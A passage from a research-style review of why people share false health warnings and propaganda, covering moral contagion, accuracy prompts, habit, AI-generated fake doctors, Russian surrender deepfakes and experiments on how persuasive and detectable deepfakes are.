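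McLoughlin and colleagues counted how often Facebook users shared links without opening them, and took this as a sign that people weren't concerned with accuracy. Links with more angry reactions were shared unopened more often, but so were links with more reactions of other kinds. This result supports a role for emotion in general more than a special role for outrage.

#### The dispute over moral-emotional words

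Related research counts words that carry both moral and emotional meaning, such as "kill", "protest" or "compassion". In 2017 Brady and colleagues reported that each such word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, an effect they called moral contagion. The tweets they studied were about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced that result from the original data and then applied the method to six other collections of tweets. Without controls for other features of the tweets, moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two of the six. They also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet, though nobody thinks these letters make people share. The letters predicted more retweets in four of the six collections, and predicted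 retweets better than moral-emotional words did in five.

If a meaningless count passes the same statistical test as a theory, passing that test is poor evidence for the theory. A meaningless count might pass because longer tweets tend to contain more of whatever is being counted and may also attract more retweets. Controlling for length can deal with that, but Burton and colleagues showed that the estimate could be positive, negative or close to zero depending on which controls a researcher chose and how they handled outliers.

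Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, responded with a replication that used a preregistered analysis of 849,266 messages. Each additional moral-emotional word in a message was associated with 15% more sharing. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12% per word, with a confidence interval of 6% to 19%. At the 12% rate, three extra words would be associated with about 40% more shares (1.12³ ≈ 1.40).

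Registering the analysis in advance keeps researchers from choosing whichever controls give a positive result, but a correlation may still have another cause, however large the sample. Experiments help more with that problem. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found that moral-emotional language increased people's intentions to share political messages. Strong partisans were the most likely to share them, and those who did looked more loyal to their own side but less open-minded. Outrage can thus also improve people's reputations, though for loyalty rather than competence.

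The effect also varies by topic. In a 2025 study of Chinese social media, *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals. The effect weakened or reversed for government policy issues. In debates where people blamed both individuals and institutions, fear drove the spread and moral wording could backfire. A video about a tap-water scandal could fall into any of these groups, depending on whom it accuses.

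### Inattention and habit

People may also share falsehoods because they aren't thinking about whether they're true. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) found that a headline's truth strongly affected how accurate people judged it to be, but had little effect on whether they intended to share it. Yet most participants said it was important to share only accurate news. The researchers concluded that social media draws people's attention away from accuracy. The sister might have doubted the doctor if someone had asked her.

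The experiments by McLoughlin and colleagues fit this account. Participants who rated accuracy could tell true headlines from false ones, but a separate group was about equally willing to share both. The gap between judgement and sharing isn't always so wide. Guinness reports in *The real reason people share so much fake news on social media* that a control group in an experiment by Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) shared 45% of true headlines and 19% of false ones. Those people were either paying some attention to accuracy or responding to some other difference between the true and false headlines.

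If inattention is a cause, reminding people about accuracy should improve what they share. Pennycook and colleagues sent such reminders to more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links to misleading websites, and those users shared higher-quality news afterwards. For *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, Martel, Rathje and colleagues brought together researchers who had disagreed about these reminders. They pooled data from 21 studies, with 27,828 participants in total, and found that reminders widened the gap between sharing of true and false news in all 70 versions of their analysis.

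The effect can be small, however. The record for *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* in FORRT's replication database lists two repeats of an earlier experiment on pandemic headlines, both rated as mixed. In one, with 1,583 people, the difference between sharing true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with a reminder and 0.10 without. So inattention probably accounts for some false sharing, but a brief reminder leaves most of it in place.

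Ceylan, Anderson and Wood put more weight on habit, arguing in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* that likes and other rewards train people to share automatically. Guinness reports that the most habitual 15% of participants made 30% to 40% of the misinformation shares in the studies. But people who share often will pass on more false posts even if they choose carefully. Showing that habit makes people less careful would require evidence that habitual sharers distinguish less well between true and false posts.

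Handley-Miner and Metskas (2025), in *Evaluation of a study from “Sharing of misinformation is habitual”*, re-examined that paper's second study using the original data and code. FORRT's entry on the paper records the reproduction as failed. It lists claims that didn't match the evidence, inflated effect sizes, and comparisons between groups defined by habit scores that the scale couldn't produce. The evaluators also found a wording error in the habit questionnaire. In the exchange published by Transparent Replications (2025), the original researchers replied that the questionnaire's four questions were highly correlated and that the results held without the faulty one.

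This was a check of one study's analysis, not a new experiment that failed to find an effect, so habit may still matter. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) offers newer evidence that rewards influence sharing. Users who received feedback from a "Trust" button came to share more accurate posts, even when those posts were less interesting. This is evidence that users learned from the new rewards, but it doesn't show that they had been sharing falsehoods automatically.

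### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | What should increase sharing of the tap-water video | Evidence from real platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | More serious harm or a cheaper precaution, even among people who doubt the doctor | No direct test; urban legends online mention hazards more than benefits |
| Reputation | An audience that can see who gave the warning and has heard blander advice | No direct test |
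| Anxiety | Viewers who are already worried and unsure whether their water is safe | Mixed results for posts expressing fear |
| Outrage | A culprit, such as a water company that hid the problem | Associations on Facebook and Twitter |
| Inattention | Anything that distracts viewers from whether the doctor is right | A field experiment on Twitter |
| Habit | Viewers who share automatically; the wording matters little | No direct test of sharing warnings |

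The explanations can also work together. A frightening claim may hold the sister's attention so completely that she never considers whether it is true. Inattention would then explain why she didn't stop to question the video, and the threat would explain why she chose to share this one over another.

Accuracy reminders would help show whether people share false warnings out of caution or inattention. Suppose a reminder lowers a viewer's estimate that the doctor is right from 50% to 10%. If she was about to share the video without thinking, she may now decide not to. If she was sharing it out of caution, she should still forward it, because 10% is far above the 0.2% threshold. So if caution is the reason, reminders should work less well on warnings about severe dangers than on other false posts. The pooled results for accuracy reminders don't separate warnings from other news, so they can't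 test this.

Comparing group chats with anonymous forums would test whether people share warnings for the sake of their reputation. Everyone in a group chat knows who sent a warning, but on an anonymous forum the sender's reputation gains little. If people shared just as many warnings anonymously, looking competent would have little to do with why they share them.

Researchers could test these motives on real platforms by looking at where sharers live. If people share out of caution or anxiety, most sharers should be in the affected city or have relatives there. People sharing out of outrage at the water company could live much further away, and habitual sharers would pass the video on wherever they lived. In the Zika tweets, greater distance from Brazil went with fewer retweets, which is consistent with caution and anxiety. But people far from an outbreak may also hear less about it and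 have fewer followers who care, so distance alone isn't enough to identify the motive.

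## False remedies, calls to act and messages of helplessness

A false post can use claims about efficacy to sell a remedy, to persuade people to share the post, or to convince them that nothing they do will help. The tap-water video sells a filter. If the doctor added "Send this to everyone you love", he would also be presenting sharing as a way to deal with the danger. If he said instead that no filter works and the city will never fix its pipes, he would be telling viewers they are helpless.

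Journalists and fact-checkers have documented many such posts, but mostly by counting views, shares or followers. Those numbers measure reach, not how many people were persuaded to believe the message, buy the product or give up.

### False cures and fake doctors

False cures can spread without AI. In 2019, Facebook users shared an article more than 800,000 times under a headline claiming that ginger was 10,000 times better than chemotherapy at killing cancer, according to Kashyap's *Why we fall for fake health information*. The headline conveys very high response efficacy, and self-efficacy is also high because anyone can buy ginger. But some people may have shared the article to mock it.

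AI makes it easy to show a doctor endorsing a false remedy. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook accounts that use AI-generated health advice in English and Spanish to promote supplements and guides. One claim was that fruit can starve cancer. The accounts have more than 81.5 million followers in total, an average of about 350,000 each. The total counts people more than once if they follow several of the accounts, and many followers never see a given post.

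Some sellers invent a doctor, as in a video described in Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media*, where a sign under the Mayo Clinic logo reads "Mayo Cliniric Medical". Others copy real doctors. Canadian physicians warn that ads using prominent doctors' likenesses are costing patients money and endangering their health, according to *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026). The *New York Times* found that ads with AI-generated doctors mostly targeted middle-aged and older women in the United States, according to *AI假醫師攻占社群平台 推銷保健品誤導消費者* (Harry, 2026).

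An investment scam can use the same structure. The threat might be poverty in retirement, the remedy a trading scheme that a deepfake celebrity credits for his fortune, and the easy next step a sign-up form.

### One campaign in detail

Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) traced a campaign that used the face of David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool. A TikTok account called @better_healthy_life posted altered footage of a conference talk he gave about health inequality. In the altered version, he appeared to describe "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of menopause in which women who get too hot at night stick one leg out from under the blanket. The fake professor then recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, an American supplements company.

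| Part of the appeal | In the video |
|---|---|
| Severity | Low: hot nights and poor sleep |
| Susceptibility | A habit that many viewers will recognise in themselves |
| Response efficacy | "Science-backed" plant extracts, and patients who sleep better within weeks |
| Self-efficacy | A link in the account's profile that leads to the shop |

Full Fact did not check whether the supplement works, so the clear falsehood is the endorsement.

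The EPPM predicts that people will respond little to a threat they consider trivial. But women who already lose sleep to hot flushes know how unpleasant they are, so the video only had to convince them that the description fitted. "OMG that's so me," one viewer commented. Another thought the products sounded good but expensive, weighing the cost of the remedy against its benefits as protection motivation theory describes.

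By the time TikTok banned the account, people had watched the video over 365,000 times, liked it 7,691 times, bookmarked it 2,878 times and left 459 comments. Taylor-Robinson learned of the video on 11 August 2025. TikTok first told his university that the video broke no rules, then stopped recommending it, and removed it only after Full Fact contacted TikTok on 24 September. The video was not typical of the account, whose other videos, including eight that showed a former head of Public Health England, drew smaller audiences.

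There is much less evidence that the video persuaded people. It consists of a few comments and a story from Taylor-Robinson about a friend's wife, who was almost taken in until her daughter told her the video was fake. Full Fact obtained no sales figures. The view count is compatible with about 36 orders, if one view in 10,000 led to a sale, or about 365, if one in 1,000 did.

Nobody has established who ran the account. Wellness Nest pays people who bring it customers (affiliate marketing), and some accounts that posted deepfakes used links with what looked like referral codes. The company told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it, but did not answer when asked whether the links had generated sales. Full Fact also found a blog that explained how to earn money from the company with deepfakes, including how to choose people to impersonate and how to avoid detection.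 Referral codes are used to count sales, so if the links were genuine affiliate links, somebody may have data showing how well the deepfakes worked.

### False cancer claims on Weibo

Written posts offer better evidence on how common false remedies are and whether they spread further than true ones. *Nature and Diffusion of Gynecologic Cancer–Related Misinformation on Social Media* (Chen, Wang and Peng, 2018) draws on 2,691 Weibo posts about breast and cervical cancer from seven randomly chosen weeks in 2015 and 2016. The researchers excluded 1,144 posts that expressed only personal feelings or experiences, and two medical students sorted the remaining 1,547 by subject and judged whether each was accurate.

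| Subject | Posts | False posts | Share false | Which spread further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, such as causes and prevalence | 749 | 287 | 38.3% | True |
| Prevention | 467 | 67 | 14.3% | False |
| Treatment | 189 | 156 | 82.5% | No significant difference |
| Diagnosis | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | Too few false posts to test |

Of the posts about treatment, 82.5% were false, a far higher share than among other posts, but not all of the false ones promoted quack cures. One of the paper's examples of a false treatment claim is that traditional Chinese medicine spares most breast cancer patients surgery. Another is that up to 60% of cancer patients need radiotherapy, a standard treatment, at some stage.

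Chen and colleagues concluded that true posts generally spread further than false ones, the opposite of what Vosoughi and colleagues found on Twitter. They suggest that publicity about celebrities with these cancers had already made Chinese users familiar with the subject, which limited the spread of falsehoods.

The overall difference is less clear than that conclusion implies. About 14% of true posts and 12% of false ones got any retweets, a gap that could be due to chance. False posts had the higher average, at 5.09 retweets against 4.06. Two false posts recommending foods such as garlic, mushrooms and red wine got 1,143 and 1,131 retweets, about 85% of all retweets of false posts.

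The prevention result is the most directly relevant to efficacy. False prevention posts got more retweets and likes than true ones and passed through more generations of resharing, although their structural virality did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues suggest that people shared the false posts because they described things anyone could do to avoid cancer, which would make the threat feel more controllable.

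However, the researchers did not code the posts for efficacy, and they defined prevention as any method of lowering the risk, so true prevention posts also offered remedies. Efficacy could explain the gap only if the false posts made stronger claims about their remedies, as one example did by stating that the HPV vaccine cuts the risk of cervical cancer by 100%. With only 67 false prevention posts, a few very popular ones could also account for much of the difference. The researchers analysed the logarithm of the retweet counts, which reduces their influence but doesn't remove it.

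### Sharing as the remedy

The thermometer-leg video ended with the request "And husbands, share this with someone you love." Husbands don't have the symptom and wouldn't take the supplement, but they can share the video. Similarly, someone who lives outside the tap-water city has no use for a filter but can still act on "warn your family".

Sharing has very high self-efficacy as a remedy because it takes only one tap. Its response efficacy depends on other people, since a forwarded warning protects a relative only if the danger is real and she acts on it. A post can also offer sharing when there is no other remedy. If the doctor said that no filter works but that enough shares would force the city to act, a frightened viewer would have an alternative to denial.

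Honest warnings can make similar requests, so a request to share is not a sign that a post is false.

It is hard to say how much such a request adds to sharing, because the studies of threat and efficacy cues described earlier did not test it separately. The protection cues in *Fake News Sharing* come close, but "Protect your family from Zika" is not a request to pass the tweet on. The thermometer-leg video can't show the effect either, because Full Fact gives no share count for it and there is no version without the request to compare it with.

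Researchers could test this directly by showing randomly chosen viewers the same post with or without the request and counting the reshares. They would need a large audience because so few viewers reshare anything. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the reshare rate from 0.6% to 0.69%, they would need about 124,000 viewers for each version. If the request doubled the rate to 1.2%, about 3,900 would be enough. They could also record who buys a filter, to find out whether people who have warned their families feel they have already done their part.

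### Messages that nothing will help

Propagandists can also attack people's belief that their actions matter. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers altered the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. They used it to urge Ukrainians to give up their weapons and to claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had fled Kyiv, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). The same day, hackers placed a deepfake of Zelensky on a Ukrainian news website. The video, about a minute long, appeared to show him telling his soldiers to surrender (Michigan Public, 2022).

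The deepfake was crude, and Ukrainian officials had warned for weeks that something like it might appear. Zelensky quickly filmed a reply that called the surrender messages a childish provocation. Fortune (2022) reported that the deepfake failed to fool the soldiers. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels also called it a fake, but boasted that it had still made some Ukrainian troops surrender, according to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024). The boast is weak evidence of persuasion because the channels had an interest in making it.

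Deepfakes have targeted Russians too. A few days after the Zelensky video, a deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing surrender circulated online. Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender* reports that one Ukrainian who posted it admitted that it was fake and praised its quality. People who watched it as a joke added to its reach without being fooled. In another deepfake, Donald Trump appears to warn Putin that he could end up like Saddam Hussein. VOA reported that its makers said they wanted to demoralise politically active Russians and had done "a good job", though, like the Telegram channels, they were judging their own side's work.

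In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that the clips had about 130,000 views within two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), a summary of an article in The Decoder. Their audience was just over a third the size of the thermometer-leg video's. The view count doesn't show how many viewers were Ukrainian or how many already supported Russia.

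Other videos show people who are not famous. For GADMO, a German-Austrian media observatory, the news agency AFP examined more than 70 accounts that shared AI-generated videos and images of supposed Ukrainian soldiers, some of them crying or deserting. Such videos often had millions of views. According to Euromaidan Press, the analysis firm LetsData calls these characters "synthetic authoritative figures", because a soldier's apparent status gives his words more weight than an anonymous post. Ukrinform's *Russia spreading fake TikTok videos* describes AI-generated street interviews in which every passer-by is pessimistic about the war. A Ukrainian government centre said the videos were meant to demoralise the public, but its statement is not evidence that they did.

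A video can suggest that resistance is useless without anyone saying so. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, counted at least 35 suspected cases of videos altered to show Russian soldiers raising flags between June and August 2026. Detection software identified at least ten as AI-altered with high confidence. The makers inserted soldiers and flags into real footage of towns that Russia had not captured, so checking the location would not expose the fake. The think tank believes the videos serve to make a Russian victory look inevitable, but that some units may also have made them to convince their commanders that they had met their deadlines.

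Propagandists can undermine voting by claiming that votes don't count, which lowers response efficacy, or by giving people the wrong date or polling place, which lowers self-efficacy. *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook* (Fornusek, 2026) describes attempts to discredit a future Ukrainian election. Russian sources falsely claimed that the vote was set for 1 December and that Zelensky was trying to delay it. A fabricated video with a Ukrainian news agency's logo described a non-existent Reuters article alleging that Zelensky had plotted to kill a minister he had dismissed. The political scientist Alyona Hurkivska told Fornusek that such campaigns aim less to prove a particular claim than to undermine trust in democracy. Distrust may not keep people at home, however, since angry citizens may be more determined to vote.

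For a message with high threat and low efficacy, the EPPM predicts fear control, which can mean avoidance, denial or rejection of the message. Some of these reactions would serve a propagandist much better than others. The propagandist succeeds if a civilian stops volunteering and following the war, but not if the civilian dismisses the video as Russian propaganda. The model doesn't predict which reaction a given viewer will have.

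A call to surrender conveys helplessness but also offers a remedy. It tells soldiers that fighting won't save them but laying down their arms will, and any soldier can do that. If soldiers believed both claims, the EPPM would predict danger control, in the form of surrender. The flag videos are closer to pure messages of helplessness, since they show a defeat and offer no way to respond.

None of these investigations measured what viewers believed or did after watching. Experiments on health messages offer little guidance, because researchers have very rarely told participants both that they can't act and that acting wouldn't work. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch a demoralising video and then ask whether they would still volunteer or vote, but doing so in wartime Ukraine would demoralise people under attack. A video about an invented country would be safer to test, though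 viewers would have far less reason to be afraid.

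## What video and a copied face add to a false message

The claim that ginger beats chemotherapy spread as a written headline, but whoever promoted the menopause supplement copied a professor's face. Video could add at least five things to a written claim, and the table shows how each might strengthen the tap-water warning.

| Addition | In the tap-water video | Perception it could raise |
|---|---|---|
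| Apparent proof | Footage of brown water running from local taps | Severity and susceptibility |
| A trusted speaker | A kidney specialist vouches for the warning and the filter | Severity, susceptibility and response efficacy |
| Vividness | A patient describes life on dialysis | Severity |
| Ease of processing | The doctor fits the filter on camera, and it looks simple | Self-efficacy |
| Cheap variants | Each city gets its own version, with a local accent | Susceptibility |

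Researchers have tested parts of this list, mostly with political videos, but they have rarely asked viewers how threatened or capable they felt. They usually measure whether viewers find a video credible or believe its claim, or what they think of the person in it. A video can mislead viewers by one of these measures but not by another. *Beyond Credibility* (2025), which reports an experiment with 802 people, points out that studies of deception often measure credibility and overlook changes in beliefs and attitudes.

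### Apparent proof

People tend to treat a recording as evidence because cameras normally film real events. The content of a fake recording determines what it seems to prove. A deepfake of a doctor giving a warning is at most evidence that a doctor gave it, while fake footage of brown tap water would seem to show the danger itself.

Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) found that people were more likely to believe a real event had occurred after watching video of it than after reading a description, according to *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022). This finding doesn't show that video makes an invented event more believable.

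Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick ran one of the first experiments on deepfakes, using a video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed had made in 2018 to educate the public. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Chadwick, 2020) explains that they cut the video into three versions and showed them to people in Britain. Of those who saw one of the two deceptive versions, 36% said they couldn't tell whether it was true, according to Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. The researchers concluded that the deepfake was more likely to make people uncertain than to mislead them, and they linked this uncertainty to lower trust in news on social media.

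In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger compared deepfake videos of invented political scandals with audio and text versions of the same scandals. They made the videos with a professional actor and partners from the technology industry. PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters* gives the sample as 5,750 Americans. Gaskell's *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* reports that the video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the same share as the text, while the audio deceived 44%. The deepfakes also made people think worse of their target, Elizabeth Warren, but only slightly more than the other formats did.

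An Irish experiment with 443 people had a similar result. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) used homemade deepfakes about scandals involving politicians such as Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. The deepfakes planted false memories of the scandals and in some cases reduced voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than simple text.

In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false claims as text, AI-generated still images or miscaptioned real video. The video was more credible and engaging than text for claims about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but not for claims about the disappearance of flight MH370.

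Video doesn't always make a false message more convincing, partly because it also gives viewers more ways to notice a fake. Groh and colleagues asked 501 people to judge 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. Participants were right 57% of the time when they read a transcript, 64% with silent video, 81% with audio alone and 86% with both picture and sound. They knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one, so people scrolling through a feed would probably do worse. They also knew how both presidents talk, whereas few viewers would know how a particular kidney specialist talks.

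### A false doctor on Facebook

The experiment closest to the tap-water video did find an advantage for video. Lee and Hameleers (2025), in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, randomly assigned 308 American Facebook users to one of three posts. Two posts, one a text and the other a 38-second video, claimed that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer and attributed the claim to Dr Sarah Jones, an invented World Health Organization expert. To make the video, the researchers put a real doctor's face on a research assistant. The third post, a control, was about a meteor shower.

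Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with three false statements about cold water. The average was 3.10 after the deepfake, 2.63 after the text and 2.41 after the meteor shower. The gap between the deepfake and the text was about 0.27 standard deviations and only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The text made no detectable difference compared with the meteor shower. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so even the people who watched the deepfake disagreed on average.

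Video helped here but not in the experiments on politicians, perhaps because the doctor was unknown. Viewers had no record of what Dr Jones usually says, and few people have firm opinions about cold water after meals. The video also opened with her picture and employer, which may have made her authority more noticeable. No group watched an ordinary recording of a doctor, so the result concerns video in general rather than face swapping, and a seller who hired an actor might have done as well.

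The cold-water claim contains a threat and a remedy. Cancer is severe, almost anyone might drink cold water after eating, and drinking hot water instead is easy. One of the three statements said that cold drinks after meals can cause diseases like cancer, and another said that hot water is better than cold after a meal. Lee and Hameleers averaged the responses to all three, so their result can't show whether the video strengthened belief in the danger, the remedy or both. Reporting the responses to each statement separately would be a simple first step towards finding out.

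The video also seemed to weaken a useful defence against misinformation, the desire to check claims that are personally relevant. Among people who read the text, those who considered cancer prevention relevant to themselves were keener to check the claim, but relevance made no detectable difference among those who watched the deepfake.

### A trusted speaker

To measure the effect of a trusted speaker, researchers need to keep the video the same and change only what viewers are told about the speaker. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,250 people in the UK in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman said she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving the car. A voiceover introduced her either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local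 GP, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions.

Viewers were about 0.68 standard deviations more convinced of Whittaker's guilt when the witness was introduced as a doctor rather than as someone with fraud convictions. Trust in the speaker thus made the accusation more persuasive, but it did not make viewers less likely to think the video was a deepfake. The experiment had no neutral introduction, so the gap could come mostly from the fraud convictions rather than the medical degree. Belief in someone's guilt also differs from perceptions of threat or efficacy. A doctor's word might matter more for whether a contaminant damages kidneys, which requires medical knowledge, than for who was driving a car.

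Copying the face of a real, well-known person is riskier for the maker, because viewers can compare the words with what that person normally says. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) made deliberately out-of-character deepfakes. The American one showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, verbally attacking immigrants. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that more than 3,000 adults took part in three surveys over a week in 2021.

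Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but they still liked the politicians less afterwards. Ratings fell most among the politicians' own supporters, perhaps because opponents' ratings were already low. The videos didn't change viewers' opinions on the subjects they covered, and American viewers did not become more sympathetic to the riot. By analogy, a deepfake of a famous doctor could harm the doctor's reputation without persuading anyone to buy the filters.

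It isn't clear how much of the damage came from video. The comparison group watched a genuine speech, so a written report of the same invented remarks might have hurt the politicians too.

### Vividness and ease of processing

A vivid message is easy to picture, which could make a harm seem more severe. Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to take in. People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to read or hear, possibly because it feels familiar.

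Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, tested whether flaws in a video reduce its credibility by making it harder to process. They filmed an actor explaining how viruses work and made several altered versions. In the first of three experiments, 333 people watched either the original or a version with a ghostly duplicate of the picture laid over it. The ghosting reduced ease of processing from 87 to 57 on a 100-point scale, and credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7.

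The third experiment used deepfakes instead. Some of the 365 participants saw an AI-generated face, some heard an AI-generated voice, some got both, and the rest watched the original. When both were AI-generated, credibility fell from 6.18 to 5.64, and viewers found the presenter less vivid. But they found the video just as easy to process and learned just as much about viruses, as measured by tests before and after. Flaws in a deepfake can therefore make it less believable, but apparently not by making it harder to follow.

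The learning result matters for self-efficacy. If a synthetic presenter teaches as well as a real one, a synthetic doctor could probably explain how to fit a filter just as clearly. Wegmann and colleagues did not examine whether viewers would then feel more able to do it.

Their comparison also shows only how a deepfake falls short of a genuine recording. They would have needed a group that read the script to measure any advantage a deepfake has over text. The flaws came from tools available in 2023, which animated a portrait only 256 pixels wide.

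Some evidence suggests that video acts through fear. Lee and colleagues found in a 2023 paper that false health posts with video created more misperceptions than posts with text or still images, partly because they made people more anxious. Such posts resemble vivid threat appeals, although anxiety is not the same as perceived severity or susceptibility. Lee and Hameleers's later paper, which cites this one, uses some of the same data, so the two don't independently confirm that health deepfakes are more persuasive.

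### How well people recognise deepfakes

Recognition rates range from no better than guessing to more than 80%, depending on the videos and on whether people are looking for fakes. In *Diverse Misinformation*, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) tested 2,016 Americans who weren't looking for fakes. They told participants that the survey was about communication styles and showed each of them two ten-second clips of unknown people. They explained what deepfakes are only afterwards, and then asked which clips had been real. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) instead asked 195 young adults to judge clips of public figures, two real and two fake for each person. The table compares these results with an experiment in which Groh and colleagues showed political videos to 302 people.

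| Study | Videos | Deepfakes recognised | Real videos recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovato and colleagues | Unknown people; viewers not expecting fakes | 28% | 75% |
| Chen and Goh | Public figures | 72% | 79% |
| Groh and colleagues | Presidents, with a voice actor | 83% | 86% |
| Groh and colleagues | Presidents, with a synthetic voice | 72% | 86% |

Participants in Lovato and colleagues' study were right about half the time overall because they called nearly three quarters of all clips real, whether or not they were. In a feed with few deepfakes, that habit would usually give the right answer but would miss most of the fakes.

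Lovato and colleagues contrast their participants' 51% accuracy with the 66% achieved in an earlier study by people looking for deepfakes in the same collection of videos. Expecting a fake probably helps, but it may not explain the whole gap. The earlier participants had chosen to visit a website about spotting deepfakes and worked through at least ten pairs of videos, while Lovato's participants had to judge two clips from memory.

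People can be bad at spotting a deepfake even when they know one is present. In a British experiment, only 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing (Hedrih, 2024, *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*).

Viewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Chen and Goh's participants were equally confident about real videos and deepfakes (3.57 and 3.56 out of 5), although they made more mistakes on the deepfakes. In a study at Utah Valley University, almost 60% of viewers thought a deepfake was real, and the most confident participants were three times as likely to be wrong, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

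#### Have newer generators changed the result?

Newer synthetic voices have made deepfakes harder to recognise. Groh and colleagues paired the same fabricated speeches with either a voice actor or a text-to-speech system trained on the presidents' voices. Recognition fell from 83% with the actor to 72% with the synthetic voice. This is better evidence than a comparison between studies from different years, because the speeches and speakers stayed the same. However, only 5 of the 16 speeches showed a statistically significant decline on their own.

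Viewers in one experiment from April 2023 already found face swapping hard to spot. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, filmed an actor confessing to a bribe and made a second version with another man's face. Without a warning, viewers gave the real and fake versions almost the same rating when asked whether the video was a deepfake (0.33 and 0.27 on a scale from −3 to 3).

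These tests used face swaps, lip-syncing and synthetic voices, not scenes from late-2026 text-to-video models such as Seedance 2.5. Viewers will probably recognize even fewer deepfakes as visible flaws disappear, since they rely on those flaws. Chen and Goh found that people who used facial appearance as a cue judged 84% of deepfakes correctly. A better generator would remove much of that cue, so viewers would have to consider whether the claim is plausible and where the video came from.

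#### Can friends correct one another?

A viewer who is fooled may have a friend who isn't. Lovato and colleagues explored this with a mathematical model in which duped people mislead their friends at a rate λ, and people who aren't duped correct their friends at a rate γ. Suppose that everyone is equally easy to fool and has k friends, chosen at random. If D is the share of people who are currently duped, the simplest version of the model is

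Rate of change of D = k × (λ − γ) × D × (1 − D)

If λ is larger than γ, everyone ends up duped, because each new victim leaves one fewer person who could correct the others. If γ is larger, the false belief dies out.

The outcome is less extreme when some people are easier to fool than others. Suppose half the population is duped at twice the rate of correction (λ = 2γ), the other half is duped at half the rate of correction (λ = γ/2), and the two groups mix freely. The model settles with two thirds of the first group and one third of the second duped, even though the people who are harder to fool keep correcting the others.

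When Lovato and colleagues added realistic networks, people with many friends were safer if those friends were diverse, because one of them was likely to recognise any given deepfake. They call this "herd correction". For people with few friends, a diverse circle mainly exposed them to more kinds of deepfake.

The model shows how correction could work, but its rates are invented, so it can't show how often correction happens. It also assumes that people who recognize a deepfake will tell their friends, but many people in a family group chat would stay silent to avoid embarrassing the sister who posted the tap-water video.

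### Versions for different audiences

AI can cheaply produce a separate tap-water video for every city, with a doctor who looks and sounds local. That could raise perceived susceptibility, because a warning from a local doctor seems to concern the viewer's own water. But resemblance to the viewer may also have a drawback.

In Lovato and colleagues' survey, people were generally slightly better at judging whether videos of people like themselves were real. On videos of people aged 18 to 29, viewers of that age scored 0.15 and viewers over 50 scored −0.02, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Familiarity may help people notice signs of a fake, but the younger viewers may also have had more practice with online video.

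An experiment on accents is consistent with this. Spearing and colleagues gave the hit-and-run witness either a British or an Indian accent, expecting British viewers to trust the British accent more. Instead, viewers found the version with the Indian accent more reliable and less likely to be fake, and it raised their perceptions of guilt by about 0.2 standard deviations more. The researchers suspect that viewers could hear the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they knew the accent well. That advantage may disappear as synthetic voices improve.

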